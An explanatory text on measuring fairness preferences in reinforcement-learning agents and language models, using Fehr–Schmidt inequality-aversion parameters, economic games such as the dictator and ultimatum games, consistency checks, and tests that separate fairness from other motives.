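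The agents penalized for being ahead were also easy to exploit, and they succeeded only when they made up most of the group.

### Other moral rewards

The 2023 simulations mentioned in the discussion of partners compared several moral rewards. Pairs of Q-learning agents played 10,000 rounds of three games, and the researchers repeated each pairing 100 times. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1.

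One type of agent received no points from the game at all, only a reward for equality:

equality = 1 − |x − y| / (x + y)

This reward is 0.4 when one player defects and 1 when both do the same thing. Like Zhang and colleagues' bonus, it doesn't favor good equal outcomes over bad ones, since 2–2 scores as high as 3–3. Two agents with this reward ended up defecting against each other in half of the runs. The researchers attribute this to unfinished learning, and in much longer runs the agents slowly moved to cooperation. But a test stopped at 10,000 rounds would have shown the agents rewarded for equality producing less of it than the other moral agents did.

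The other agents received either the total of both players' points, a penalty for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, or a reward for cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, they always cooperated with each other, but a selfish partner exploited them in every run. The equality agents defected against selfish partners and so avoided being exploited.

A mixed agent's reward gave equal weight to equality and cooperation, each scaled from 0 to 1, but the agent behaved almost exactly like the one rewarded only for cooperating. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating gives the mixed agent a reward of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, and defecting gives it 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The agent's choice changes the cooperation score by 1 but the equality score by only 0.6, so equal weights did not give the two goals equal influence. The same can happen with money and fairness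 even when both are scaled to the same range.

### Taking the weight from people

In all of these experiments, a researcher chose the weights. A designer who would rather use people's own weights can try inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain people's observed behaviour.

Oliveira and colleagues (2025) used this method to learn how altruistic two cultural groups were. Participants played a version of the video game Overcooked, in which players cook and deliver onion soup (University of Washington, 2025). One player has further to walk, and the other can help by giving away onions. Helping took time and lowered the helper's own score (ScienceBlog). The participants were 300 American adults, of whom 190 identified as white and 110 as Latino (ScienceBlog). The Latino participants helped more on average. The agents trained on each group's behaviour learned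 this difference and showed it in new situations that called for altruism.

The method could supply a fairness weight for the ultimatum or dictator game, but the designer still has to choose which terms the reward can include. If the only options are money and equal payoffs, the algorithm has to attribute every refusal to one or the other, even refusals meant to punish the proposer. Similarly, in the soup game, a player who was too busy to notice that the other needed onions would look less altruistic than she is.

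A reward fitted to a group's average behavior may also describe nobody in the group. If half the people in a dictator game give nothing and half give $5 out of $10, the average gift is $2.50, which no one gave. The simple weighted sum in the previous section can't produce a gift of $2.50 either.

### People who know that they are training an AI

The estimate can also be wrong because people may play differently when they know their choices will train an AI. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited 217 people to respond to offers in the ultimatum game. Each person saw 24 offers of between 1 and 6 dollars out of 10, half labelled as coming from another person and half from an AI. The researchers told one group that its answers would train an AI that the participants would meet in a later session. This group refused offers of 1 to 3 dollars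 significantly more often than the control group, whether the offers were labelled as coming from a person or an AI.

Participants may have refused low offers to get better ones from the AI later. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with over 330 people and told some participants that only others would encounter the AI they trained. These participants refused low offers about as often as those who expected to encounter it themselves. In this experiment, both training groups also accepted fewer $4 offers than the control group.

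Refusing an offer cost participants very little, because they received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Turning down 3 dollars cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might not do the same when the stakes are higher.

A small change in behaviour can greatly shift the estimate of a person's Fehr–Schmidt α, the penalty for earning less than the other player. Someone who refuses 2 dollars out of 10 but accepts 3 has an α between 0.33 and 0.75. If she also refuses 3 because she is training an AI, but still accepts 4, the estimate rises to between 0.75 and 2. An agent built from her answers would then refuse offers that she would normally accept.

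A larger set of experiments suggests that the change can outlast the training. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), participants who had trained an AI returned for a session that they knew would not train one, and they kept playing as they had before. The paper reports five experiments, each with about 200 to 300 people according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. A designer therefore can't get an undistorted measure just by telling the same people that the training is over. People who have never trained an AI would be a better source.

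People's reasons for refusing low offers are harder to establish. In those experiments, a refusal might teach an AI proposer to make better offers. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) instead had people train an AI responder, which would later answer their own proposals or other people's. Someone who wanted the most money should accept low offers, both to earn more now and to teach the AI to do the same later. Participants still rejected unfair offers. The researchers take this as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train an AI, though participants could also have been deliberately teaching it to insist on fair treatment.

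Treiman and colleagues treat the change as a bias in the training data, which it is for some purposes. A designer who wants a simulated responder to refuse offers as often as people do should use choices made by people who weren't training anything. But for deciding how fairly an agent should treat others, the choices people make when they know they are teaching it may be closer to what they want from it.

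## Estimating the trade-off from an agent's choices

When an agent has learned from human behaviour, its fairness weight is unknown. Even when a designer has set the weight, the agent may not have trained long enough to act on it. In both cases, the tester has to estimate from the agent's choices how much money it gives up for a fairer division. She freezes the trained agent, gives it lists of choices at different prices and stakes, and checks that its answers are consistent. She then fits a preference model to some of the answers and uses it to predict the rest.

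### Why one average offer is not enough

A dictator with the Fehr–Schmidt reward gives nothing whenever β, the penalty for being ahead, is below 0.5. Giving nothing is therefore equally consistent with a β of 0 and a β of 0.49.

Ultimatum offers reveal even less, because they also depend on what the proposer expects the responder to refuse. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, therefore did not estimate β from them. So many of their responders refused low offers that a proposer who cared only about money would have done best to offer half of her 20 pounds. An equal split would have earned her 10 pounds, compared with an average of 9.00 to 9.60 for offers between 6 and 9 pounds.

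The simulations by Zhang and colleagues have the same problem. Their proposers offered half at fairness weights of both 0.5 and 0.8, so someone who saw only the offers couldn't tell the two groups apart.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates β, the penalty for being ahead, from the average ultimatum offer, and α, the penalty for being behind, from the responder's acceptance threshold. The researchers repeated each configuration 100 times, which makes the average offer more precise, but a language model that offers half to avoid a refusal would still appear to dislike being ahead.

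### Finding the point of indifference

The tester first copies the agent and switches off learning and random actions in the copy. If the copy kept learning, the test could change its preferences. If it acted randomly one time in ten, with two options per question, about one answer in 20 would be the opposite of what it prefers.

She then needs questions in which the cost of equality changes gradually. Blanco and colleagues gave 72 people a modified dictator game with 21 rows. In each row, the dictator could either keep 20 pounds and leave the other player nothing, or choose an equal split. The equal split rose from 0 pounds each in the first row to 20 pounds each in the last, so most people switched to it at some point.

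Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the 20–0 split is worth 20 − 20β and an equal split of x–x is worth x. A player who is indifferent between them has

β = 1 − x/20

An agent that is indifferent between 20–0 and 12–12 therefore has a β of 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. Neighbouring rows differ by 0.05 in β, so a more exact estimate requires steps smaller than a dollar.

To estimate α, the tester presents the frozen agent with every possible ultimatum offer. If the lowest share it accepts is 0.3, α is 0.3/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75. The estimate becomes less exact as this threshold approaches half. A person who accepts 6 pounds out of 20 but refuses 5 has an α between 0.5 and 0.75. One who accepts 10 but refuses 9 could have any α above 4.5. Blanco and colleagues recorded 4.5 for such people, but a tester should report "at least 4.5".

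The fitted α and β also predict choices that were not on either list. The fitted agent should prefer 8–2 to 5–5, because 8 − 0.4 × 6 = 5.6 is more than 5. A money-only agent would make the same choice, so this check shows only that β is below 0.5. A choice between 9–1 and 6–6 distinguishes the two agents. The fitted agent values 9–1 at 9 − 0.4 × 8 = 5.8, so it should take 6–6, whereas a money-only agent would take 9–1. An agent that passes both checks has a β between 0.375 and 0.5. To check α, the tester can offer a choice between 4–6 and 3–3. The fitted agent should take 3–3, giving up a dollar to avoid being two dollars behind.

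If the agent uses a Q-table, the designer has to include the lists in its training, so the estimate mainly shows whether training produced the agent the designer specified.

### Changing the price and the stakes

In the modified dictator game, the unequal option is always 20–0. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) more freely varied the price of giving by asking 176 economics students to divide tokens worth different amounts to the two players. If a token is worth 1 point to the dictator and 2 to the recipient, giving the recipient a point costs the dictator half a point. Most participants faced eight budgets, and 34 faced eleven, with prices from a quarter of a point to 4 points per point given.

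If an agent pays p points to give the other player one point, the gap between them narrows by 1 + p points. This changes the agent's Fehr–Schmidt value by −p + β(1 + p), so giving is worthwhile if β is greater than p/(1 + p).

| Price of giving one point | Lowest β at which giving pays | Agent with β = 0.4 | Average share of tokens that people gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | Equalises payoffs | 37% |
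| 0.33 | 0.25 | Equalises payoffs | 32% |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | Equalises payoffs | 30–32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | Keeps everything | 17–24% |
| 2 | 0.67 | Keeps everything | 21% |
| 3 | 0.75 | Keeps everything | 20% |
| 4 | 0.80 | Keeps everything | 9% |

The row with a price of 1 is the ordinary dictator game, which by itself shows only that the agent's β is below 0.5. Adding the other rows narrows β to between 0.33 and 0.50.

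The human averages change more gradually than the agent's choices because they combine the selfish, equalising and total-maximising participants described earlier. Of the 176 students, 6% gave every token to whichever player got more points for it. When tokens were worth more to the other player, these students gave them all away, which a Fehr–Schmidt player with a positive α would never do. If an agent does this, the tester needs a formula that includes the total payoff.

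Changing the stakes can also show that the tester has assumed the wrong formula. Suppose an agent's reward is the squared penalty described earlier, with k = 0.05, but the tester assumes the Fehr–Schmidt formula. Taking all of a sum S is worth S − 0.05S² to the agent, so she estimates β as 0.05S, which is 0.2 for a list that starts from 4 dollars, 0.5 for 10 dollars and 1.0 for 20 dollars. If she had used only the 10-dollar list, she would have reported a β of 0.5 and mispredicted the agent's choices at other stakes.

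### Do the choices fit any preference at all?

Before choosing a formula, the tester can check whether any stable preference could have produced the choices. For example, suppose an agent divides 60 tokens between itself and a partner. When tokens are worth 1 point to the agent and 2 to its partner, it chooses 50 points for itself and 20 for the partner. When tokens are worth 2 to the agent and 1 to its partner, it chooses 20 for itself and 50 for the partner. In each case, it could have had the other outcome for 45 tokens, with 15 left over. Its choices therefore imply that it prefers each outcome to the other, and no weight on fairness can explain both.

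The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including those that appear only through a chain of several choices. Economists measure a violation's severity by how much the budgets must shrink to remove it. In this example, both must shrink to 45/60 of their size, so the agent's efficiency index is 0.75. A fully consistent agent has an index of 1, and Andreoni and Miller treated 0.95 as the lowest acceptable value. Of their 176 participants, 18 violated at least one of the axioms they tested, but only three had an index below 0.95.

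This result is informative only if someone choosing at random would usually violate the axioms. Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 random choosers and found that 78% violated them on the eight budgets and 95% on the eleven. About one random agent in five would therefore appear consistent on the eight budgets.

A simpler check for the modified dictator game is that the agent should switch to the equal split once and never switch back. Blanco and colleagues excluded 11 of their 72 participants because they had no single switching point in this game or no single acceptance threshold in the ultimatum game. Without this check, a tester who only counted equal choices could mistake an agent that chooses at random for one with a β of 0.5, because both would take the equal split in about half of the 21 rows.

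An agent that always keeps everything easily passes a consistency test, so passing is not a sign of fairness. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 had an average consistency index above 0.997 in each of four types of choice, including sharing with others. This was higher than people score in comparable tests, but the experiment used relatively few budgets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these tests treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the choice, whereas the theory assumes one agent choosing from explicit budgets. If rewording the prompt changes the split, the tester has to decide whether the model is inconsistent or has understood the question differently.

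### Fitting a model and predicting new choices

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) follows the same order for attitudes to risk. The researchers first checked which consistency conditions each model satisfied and then estimated how strongly it avoided risk.

For a frozen agent that always gives the same answer, the switching points are enough to estimate α and β. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the tester also has to estimate how often it makes errors. In a common version, the chance of choosing option A over option B is

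P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(value of A − value of B)))

The number λ measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At a λ of 0, it chooses at random. With a λ of 1 and a β of 0.4, the agent values a 20–0 split at 12 and a 13–13 split at 13, so it takes the equal split 73% of the time. If the equal split rises to 16–16, the agent takes it 98% of the time. The tester finds the values of α, β and λ that make the recorded choices most probable. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also separates preferences from errors. Its inequality weight can be negative, which allows for a model that seeks inequality.

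The fitted values should then predict choices that the tester left out of the fit. If the agent is a network, she can also leave these choices out of its training. The prediction has to do better than a simple rule. On Andreoni and Miller's eleven budgets, an agent with a β of 0.4 keeps everything on seven, so always predicting "keep everything" would be right seven times out of eleven.

Blanco and colleagues ran this kind of test on people, using α and β from two games to predict the same people's behaviour in others. The predictions were close for the group as a whole but often wrong for individuals. In the ultimatum game, the formula predicted that the 33 people with a β above 0.5 would offer half. In total, 29 people offered half, but only 18 of them were among those 33. The other 11 were among the 26 people with a β below 0.5, and the difference between the two groups' rates was not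 significant. In a game about contributing to a common fund, 13 of the 20 people with a β below 0.3 contributed something, although the formula predicted they would give nothing.

Andreoni and Miller had more success, but they were predicting averages. The preferences they estimated from dictator games roughly matched average giving in other dictator experiments. They also implied a cooperation rate of 6% to 22% in an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment, where the actual rate was 20%. A tester should therefore compare predictions with choices agent by agent, and hold back at least one different game for testing, as well as some rows of the same list.

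### One agent or many

To find out whether a training method reliably leads to the same result, the tester has to train more agents rather than test one frozen agent more often. Zhang and colleagues averaged 100 runs for each combination of weight and bonus. If 85% of runs end with equal splits, the margin of error is about ±7 percentage points with 100 runs and ±16 with 20.

The tester should estimate α and β separately for each agent and report all the values. If 16 agents have a β of 0.6 and four have a β of 0.1, the average is 0.5. A dictator with a β of 0.5 would be indifferent between giving half and giving nothing, but none of the 20 agents is indifferent.

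### What people's α and β are

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) is the largest collection of human estimates. It combines 289 estimates from 40 articles, most of them based on college students.

| | Penalty for being behind (α) | Penalty for being ahead (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.467 | 0.331 |
| 95% interval for the average | 0.302 to 0.642 | 0.266 to 0.396 |
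| Median estimate | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Estimates of zero or below | 57 of 145 | 21 of 144 |
| Average from games such as the ultimatum game | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Average from individual choices such as the dictator game | 0.12 | 0.31 |

The first two rows give more weight to precise estimates, while the others count all estimates equally. Fehr and Schmidt assumed a distribution with an average α of 0.85, almost twice the weighted average here. The estimates also give little support to their assumption that α is at least as large as β, since α was larger in only about 40% of the pairs.

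The difference between estimates of α from games and from individual choices matters most for a tester. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, for example, 34 participants received fixed allocations of tokens and chose what each token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. In one case, the participant had 10 tokens and the other player had 130. A Fehr–Schmidt player with an α above 10/120, or about 0.08, would choose 0 cents and leave both with nothing. Only one of the 34 ever did so, although ultimatum responders often reject offers that are far less unequal. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that estimates from games also include a desire to respond to the other player's behavior, which the tests in the next section try to separate from a dislike of inequality. Until the two are separated, a tester should compare an agent's α only with human estimates from the same kind of task.

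The choice of human benchmark can also change how a model's α is interpreted. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* gives typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α. By that standard, a model with an α of 0.5 is unusually tolerant of earning less than others, but its α is close to Nunnari and Pozzi's average.

Average values do not make an agent behave like an average person either. With an α of 0.467 and a β of 0.331, an agent accepts ultimatum offers from 24% upwards, which is plausible for a human responder, but as a dictator it gives nothing, unlike most people. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025), a review of the wider evidence, concludes that purely selfish people are a minority. To imitate a population, a designer should train many agents with different values, drawn from a study that reports α and β for each person. In Blanco and colleagues' data, 56% of people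 had a β of at least 0.5, and a person's α was unrelated to their β.

### Rewards that are not dollars, and weights that nobody measured

The estimates so far assume that a dollar in the game is worth the same to the agent as a dollar in the tester's calculation. This can fail when a designer rescales rewards to make training more stable. If the designer caps the money reward at 1 point per round, keeping 8 dollars and keeping 5 dollars both earn 1 point, so even a tiny fairness bonus makes the agent choose 5–5 over 8–2. The tester would record that the agent gave up 3 dollars for equality, although it lost no reward. The tester should therefore check how the program converts dollars into reward before estimating how much money the agent gives up for fairness.

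A fairness weight that researchers set in the program is also not a measurement. Zhang and colleagues set the weight to 0.5, so reporting that their agents "turned out to put a weight of 0.5 on fairness" would present an input as a result.

A designer can use the known weights to test the measuring procedure. If the fairness value is minus the gap between the payoffs, a fairness weight of w corresponds to a β of w/(1 − w). The designer can train agents with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and give them to a colleague without telling her which is which. If the procedure works, her estimates of β from the modified dictator game should be close to 0.11, 0.25 and 0.43.

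If an agent switches too late or several times, its training may have been too short. With the learning settings from the earlier four-situation test and the 21 rows in random order, an agent with a β of 0.4 that first settled on 20–0 over 13–13 needs about 10,500 rounds on average to change to the equal split. If training stops earlier, the agent's choices may still depend on which option it tried first in each row.

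## Tests that separate concern for fairness from other causes

An agent can make consistent choices and still split evenly for reasons unrelated to its partner's payoff. Economists have the same problem with people, and they usually test for it by changing one rule of the game and seeing whether the choice changes too. The table lists the main rival explanations of a fair choice. The last column gives the expected result for an agent with the Fehr–Schmidt reward, where α is 1 and β is 0.6.

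| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right | Fehr–Schmidt agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of rejection | Remove the veto, or let the proposer keep its share after a refusal | Offers fall to zero | Still offers half |
| Hope of later reward | Play one round with a stranger who learns nothing from it | Accepts any positive offer and gives nothing | Still refuses 3 dollars and gives half |
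| Habit from training | Send the gift to an empty seat | Still gives half | Gives nothing |
| Sensitivity to framing | Rename or reorder the buttons, or add an option to take money | The choice changes | Same choice |
| Wish to punish the proposer | Let a random device choose the offer | Accepts low offers | Still refuses 3 dollars |
| Indifference to cost in general | Raise the cost of an action that affects nobody else | Keeps paying | Stops when the cost exceeds the gain |

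### Removing the veto

People give less when the recipient cannot reject their offer, as in the dictator game. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) puts the usual gift at about 20% of the sum, lower than Engel's average of 28%.

EconPort's *Mini-Ultimatum Game Experiment*, a teaching guide, adds two dictator games to a small ultimatum game to separate motives in both roles. A tester could do this by letting the proposer choose only between 8–2 and 5–5. In one control game, the proposer makes the same choice but the responder has no say, so a proposer who picked 5–5 for fear of rejection will now pick 8–2. In the other, there is no proposer, and the responder chooses between 8–2 and 0–0. A responder who used to refuse 8–2 to punish the proposer will now take the 2 dollars, while one who dislikes inequality will still choose 0–0.

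A trained agent, unlike a person who reads new instructions, may not detect that the game has changed. Suppose a money-only agent has learned to offer 4 dollars to a partner that refuses anything less. If the tester freezes the agent and removes the veto, it still offers 4, because its Q-values haven't changed. The tester has to let a copy continue learning with the same reward. The Q-value for giving nothing then passes 6, the value of offering 4, the ninth time the copy tries it. This takes about 1,000 rounds if the copy makes a random offer in one round out of ten. An agent with a β of 0.6 would not switch to giving nothing, because keeping all 10 dollars has a value of only 4 for it.

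### Refusals that don't hurt the proposer

In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) had people play 24 rounds of the ultimatum game and 24 of the impunity game, where rejecting an offer costs only the responder. In each round, the proposer offered either half or 20%. Only the responder knew which game they were playing, so proposers made unfair offers about equally often in both. Responders rejected 33.3% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game.

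The experiment also prevented responders from gaining later by refusing an offer. Players changed partners at random after every round and could not recognise each other, and proposers learned only their total points, and only after the last round. A refusal therefore could not teach a proposer to be more generous or earn the responder a reputation for toughness. Responders in the ultimatum game still turned down a third of the unfair offers.

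A Fehr–Schmidt responder should never refuse in the impunity game. With an α of 1, accepting 2 dollars out of 10 is worth 2 − 6 = −4, while refusing is worth 0 − 8 = −8, because the proposer still keeps 8 dollars. A responder who wants to punish the proposer should also accept, since refusing costs the proposer nothing. But an agent that has learned to refuse anything below 3 dollars would refuse as often in the impunity game as in the ultimatum game.

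The human counterpart of such a rule might be anger that overrides a person's other goals. Participants reported more anger at unfair offers in the impunity game but seldom refused them, so anger alone doesn't explain the refusals. Some earlier experiments with this game found hardly any refusals, while others found about as many as in the ultimatum game. One suggested reason was that Bolton and Zwick, who found few, had not used the words "accept" and "reject", but Buskens and colleagues used those words and still found few refusals. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* also reported more refusals in the ultimatum game than in the impunity game, for offers of 30%, 20% and 10% of the sum.

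An agent may also act fairly only when others can identify it. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes experiments in which reinforcement-learning agents with an extra reward for reputation were either anonymous or identifiable. A fairness test can include the same two conditions. The researchers also checked that agents earned less from the extra reward than from the game itself. The same check is useful for fairness rewards, because an agent that gets nearly all its reward from the fairness term loses little reward by giving money away.

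### Who chose the offer, and what else was possible

Responders in Blount's experiment were willing to accept lower offers when a random device chose the split, which suggests that some of them rejected low offers from people to punish the proposer. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* cites similar evidence that people reject significantly fewer offers when they believe they are playing against a computer. But if nobody receives the computer's share, a responder who dislikes inequality also has no reason to reject a low offer, because accepting it leaves no other person ahead. To separate dislike of inequality from the desire to punish, a test should use a random device to choose the split and still give the rest to another player. An artificial responder also has to observe whether the offer was random, and it needs training with both random offers and offers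 chosen by a proposer.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, kept the offer the same and changed what else the proposer could have offered. Responders' rejection rates differed systematically with the alternative. *Fairness overrides reputation* reports a replication in which the offer was always 8–2. People rejected it most often when the proposer could have offered 5–5, less often when the alternative was 2–8, and less often still when the proposer had no choice or the only alternative was to keep everything.

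A Fehr–Schmidt responder with an α of 1 would refuse 8–2 in all four games, because that offer's payoffs are the same in each. Falk and colleagues conclude that models based only on final payoffs can't fully explain why people punish. If an agent trained with this reward changes its response to 8–2 depending on what else the proposer could have offered, it may have learned that refusals lead to better offers from proposers who could offer 5–5.

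The human pattern is harder to model than to detect. In *Reciprocity models revisited*, Hinz, Nicklisch and Sommer (2024) ran twelve small ultimatum games online with almost 500 participants. One model they tested measures unkindness, as Rabin's does, by how far an offer falls below the midpoint of what the proposer could have given, but offers further below the midpoint were not always rejected more often. A second model, which multiplies the inequality of the offer by a number for how deliberate it was, predicted behaviour well when proposers had two options but not when they had four. A tester who wants to know whether an agent responds to intentions should therefore start with games that give the proposer two options.

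### Adding an option to take money

List gave both players 5 dollars and the dictator another 5, which she could share. In other versions, the dictator could also take money from the other player.

| Version | Dictators | Share who gave money | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
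| Give or take up to $5, after both players worked for their money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts the same share of givers in every version. A gift of $2.50 leaves both players with $7.50, so a dictator with a β above 0.5 should give that amount in every version. A dictator with a β below 0.5 should take as much as the rules allow. Yet the option to take a single dollar halved the share of givers. Nicholas Bardsley found a similar effect in an earlier experiment, in which dictators could give up to seven units and take up to two.

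List suggests that the available actions change what people think others expect of them. Giving nothing is the most selfish option when dictators can only give, but if they can also take 5 dollars, those who give nothing can still see themselves as decent. Working for the money seems to have changed expectations again, because 66% of the dictators in the last version neither gave nor took anything.

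Adding an option to take money also tests whether an artificial agent is picking the middle of the menu. In List's first version, the middle of the range is $2.50, which is also the equal split. With the option to take up to $5, the middle is zero. An agent that gives $2.50 in the first case and nothing in the second may be responding to the layout of the buttons. The ordinary $10 game with buttons from 0 to 10 has the same weakness as List's first version, because the middle button is the equal split.

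### Choosing not to know

People also behave less fairly when they can avoid learning how their choice affects the other player. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2006) tested this, and *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) gives the details. The dictator chooses between A, which pays her $6, and B, which pays her $5. In the first version, dictators knew that the other player would get $1 from A and $5 from B, and 74% chose B.

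In the second version, there is an even chance that the other player's payoffs are swapped, so that A gives that player 5 dollars and B gives 1. The dictator can find out whether they are swapped by clicking a button, which is free. 44% of dictators did not click, and 86% of these chose A. Among those who clicked and learned that A would leave the other player with 1 dollar, 25% chose A.

Later studies have generally supported the result. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original paper. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) found that 45% of 3,332 participants across 14 studies stayed ignorant, with the share ranging from 16% to 73%. The share depends on details such as whether ignorance is the default, and some people may stay ignorant because they aren't paying attention. Spiekermann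 adds that participants may sincerely believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help.

An agent with the Fehr–Schmidt reward and a β of 0.6 should look. If it looks, it can choose the equal split in one case and A in the other, for an average reward of (5 + 5.4)/2 = 5.2. If it doesn't, its best choice is A, for an average reward of (3 + 5.4)/2 = 4.2. A money-only agent chooses A whatever it finds, so looking doesn't change its reward. The tester can charge 10 cents to look, which only the Fehr–Schmidt agent should pay.

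The agent's decision to look also depends on how the designer programs the penalty. If the program deducts reward only for inequality that the agent has observed, choosing A without looking earns the full 6 points. The agent will then learn not to look, even though its reward includes a penalty for inequality.

### Raising the cost of helping

Animal researchers measure how strongly an animal wants a reward by increasing the number of responses required to get it, for example from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and then 32. The point at which the animal gives up is called the break point. Researchers can also make the reward worthless to see whether the animal keeps responding. An animal that was acting to get the reward stops, while one acting out of habit continues.

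Mao and colleagues applied these ideas to helping. They give the example of a charity volunteer who may want to help the community or to impress a date. If the date starts working elsewhere and the volunteer quits, impressing the date was probably the motive. If the volunteer stays, longer shifts can show how much the work matters to them. The researchers' measure is *cost insensitivity*, the degree to which a behaviour persists as it becomes more expensive. By their proposal, one individual acts more morally than another if it meets two criteria:

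1. It is less sensitive to cost when the behaviour is morally relevant.
2. It still adapts to cost when the behaviour is morally neutral.

The second criterion excludes individuals who always ignore what they give up. For example, a volunteer who never leaves any activity early, however long it lasts, may be inflexible rather than devoted to the charity.

Their experiment used the tall and short agents described earlier. Even at a shrub, only 30% of the short agent's attempts to grasp fruit succeed. The program counts a helping event when the short agent tries and fails to grasp a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks that fruit and drops it, and the short agent eats it.

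To make helping harder, the researchers widened the desert between the yellow fruit at the top of the map and the red fruit at the bottom. The desert's width was 0 or an odd number up to 15 in training, and an even number from 0 to 20 in evaluation. The even widths from 2 to 14 were new to the agents but within the training range, and 16, 18 and 20 were beyond it. The agents' networks were fixed during evaluation, but their memory let them adapt to what they observed.

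The tall agent's reward was the fruit it ate minus a smoothed penalty for being ahead of the short agent, whose only reward was its own fruit. The researchers trained three tall agents, with β values of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Helping declined as the desert widened. The agent with a β of 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with 0.5, and the agent with 0.25 did not help at all once the desert widened.

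### Why the experiment doesn't settle the moral question

The result fits the first criterion, but Mao and colleagues did not test the second. They write that they can't yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition, because an agent that keeps helping may just be inflexible. They also think the tall agents would be unlikely to understand the change and adjust their behavior if the short agent were removed.

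Removing the short agent would require a new measure, because helping events can't happen without the short agent. The tester could count how often the tall agent crosses the desert or drops yellow fruit. In another neutral test, the tester could put extra fruit for the tall agent on the far side and widen the desert until the trip was no longer worthwhile. An agent that still crossed would fail the second criterion. The researchers had only one tall agent at each β, so they can't show how much of the difference came from chance in training. A repeat of the experiment should use many random seeds.

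It is also unclear how much reward the agents lost by helping. With the published smoothing factor of 0.975, a single fruit adds as much as 40 in all to the agent's running totals. For an agent that stays ahead, even a β of 0.25 can therefore subtract up to 10 times the reward for a fruit, although discounting and the end of the episode reduce this. Such an agent might earn more by eating less, and it would then lose no reward by spending time in the desert. Eating less would also narrow its lead without counting as help. The tester should therefore record the width of the desert and how much each agent eats, and compare each agent's total reward with and without helping.

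### A moral motive or a larger coefficient?

One would expect Mao and colleagues' ordering from the rewards alone. In a one-round game, a Fehr–Schmidt agent that is ahead will sacrifice up to β/(1 − β) points to give its partner one point. This limit is 0.33 points for a β of 0.25, 1 for 0.5 and 3 for 0.75. Raising β raises the limit, so a test of whether the agent keeps giving as the sacrifice grows partly measures a number that the designer chose.

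The experiment still tests whether training worked. The tall agents had to work out which fruit their partner needed and respond to deserts wider than any they had seen. If the agent with the highest β had stopped helping at a width of 16, the tester would have learned that its behaviour didn't extend beyond its training conditions.

Persistence also doesn't reveal the agent's goal. Suppose a money-only agent earns 3 points each time it gives its partner a point. It will pay up to 3 points to help, like the agent with a β of 0.75. Both could also meet the second criterion by giving up neutral actions that no longer earn points. The tester can distinguish them by removing the payment before raising the cost. The money-only agent should then learn to stop helping.

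A person's moral motives have some strength relative to her other motives, and describing that strength as a number would not make them less moral. So even if the other agent's help comes only from a coefficient, that would not by itself show that its motive isn't moral. Cost tests can measure how much an agent gives up and rule out some selfish reasons for doing so. The later discussion of moral cognition considers whether a penalty written by a designer can count as a moral reason.

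### Two agents that both offer half

Suppose a tester receives two trained proposers, Red and Blue, that both offer 5 dollars out of 10 in every ultimatum game. She doesn't know that Red's reward counts only money, while Blue has the Fehr–Schmidt reward with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6. Both trained with a partner that refuses any offer below 5 dollars.

She first freezes both agents and removes the partner's veto. Both still offer 5, but she can't conclude anything from this because neither could learn that lower offers now succeed. In each of the following tests, she then trains a fresh copy of each agent with its original reward until its choices settle.

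| Test | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game over 10 dollars | Gives nothing | Gives 5 |
| Gift to an empty seat | Gives nothing | Gives nothing |
| List's game with taking up to 5 dollars | Takes 5 | Gives 2.50 |
| Hidden payoffs, with a 10-cent fee to look | Doesn't look and chooses A | Looks, and chooses the equal split when A would hurt its partner |
| Rising price of giving the partner a dollar | Never gives | Gives until the price reaches 1.50 |
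| Button that earns 3 dollars with no partner present, at a rising cost | Stops when the cost passes 3 | Stops when the cost passes 3 |

Red's offer of 5 was the most profitable one to make to a strict partner, and Red gives nothing when its partner has no veto. Blue, however, gives up $5 even when nobody can refuse its offer. It gives nothing to an empty seat, so it isn't just repeating the action it learned in training. Blue also gives $2.50 when that is no longer the middle option, and it stops pressing the neutral button when pressing it costs more than it earns.

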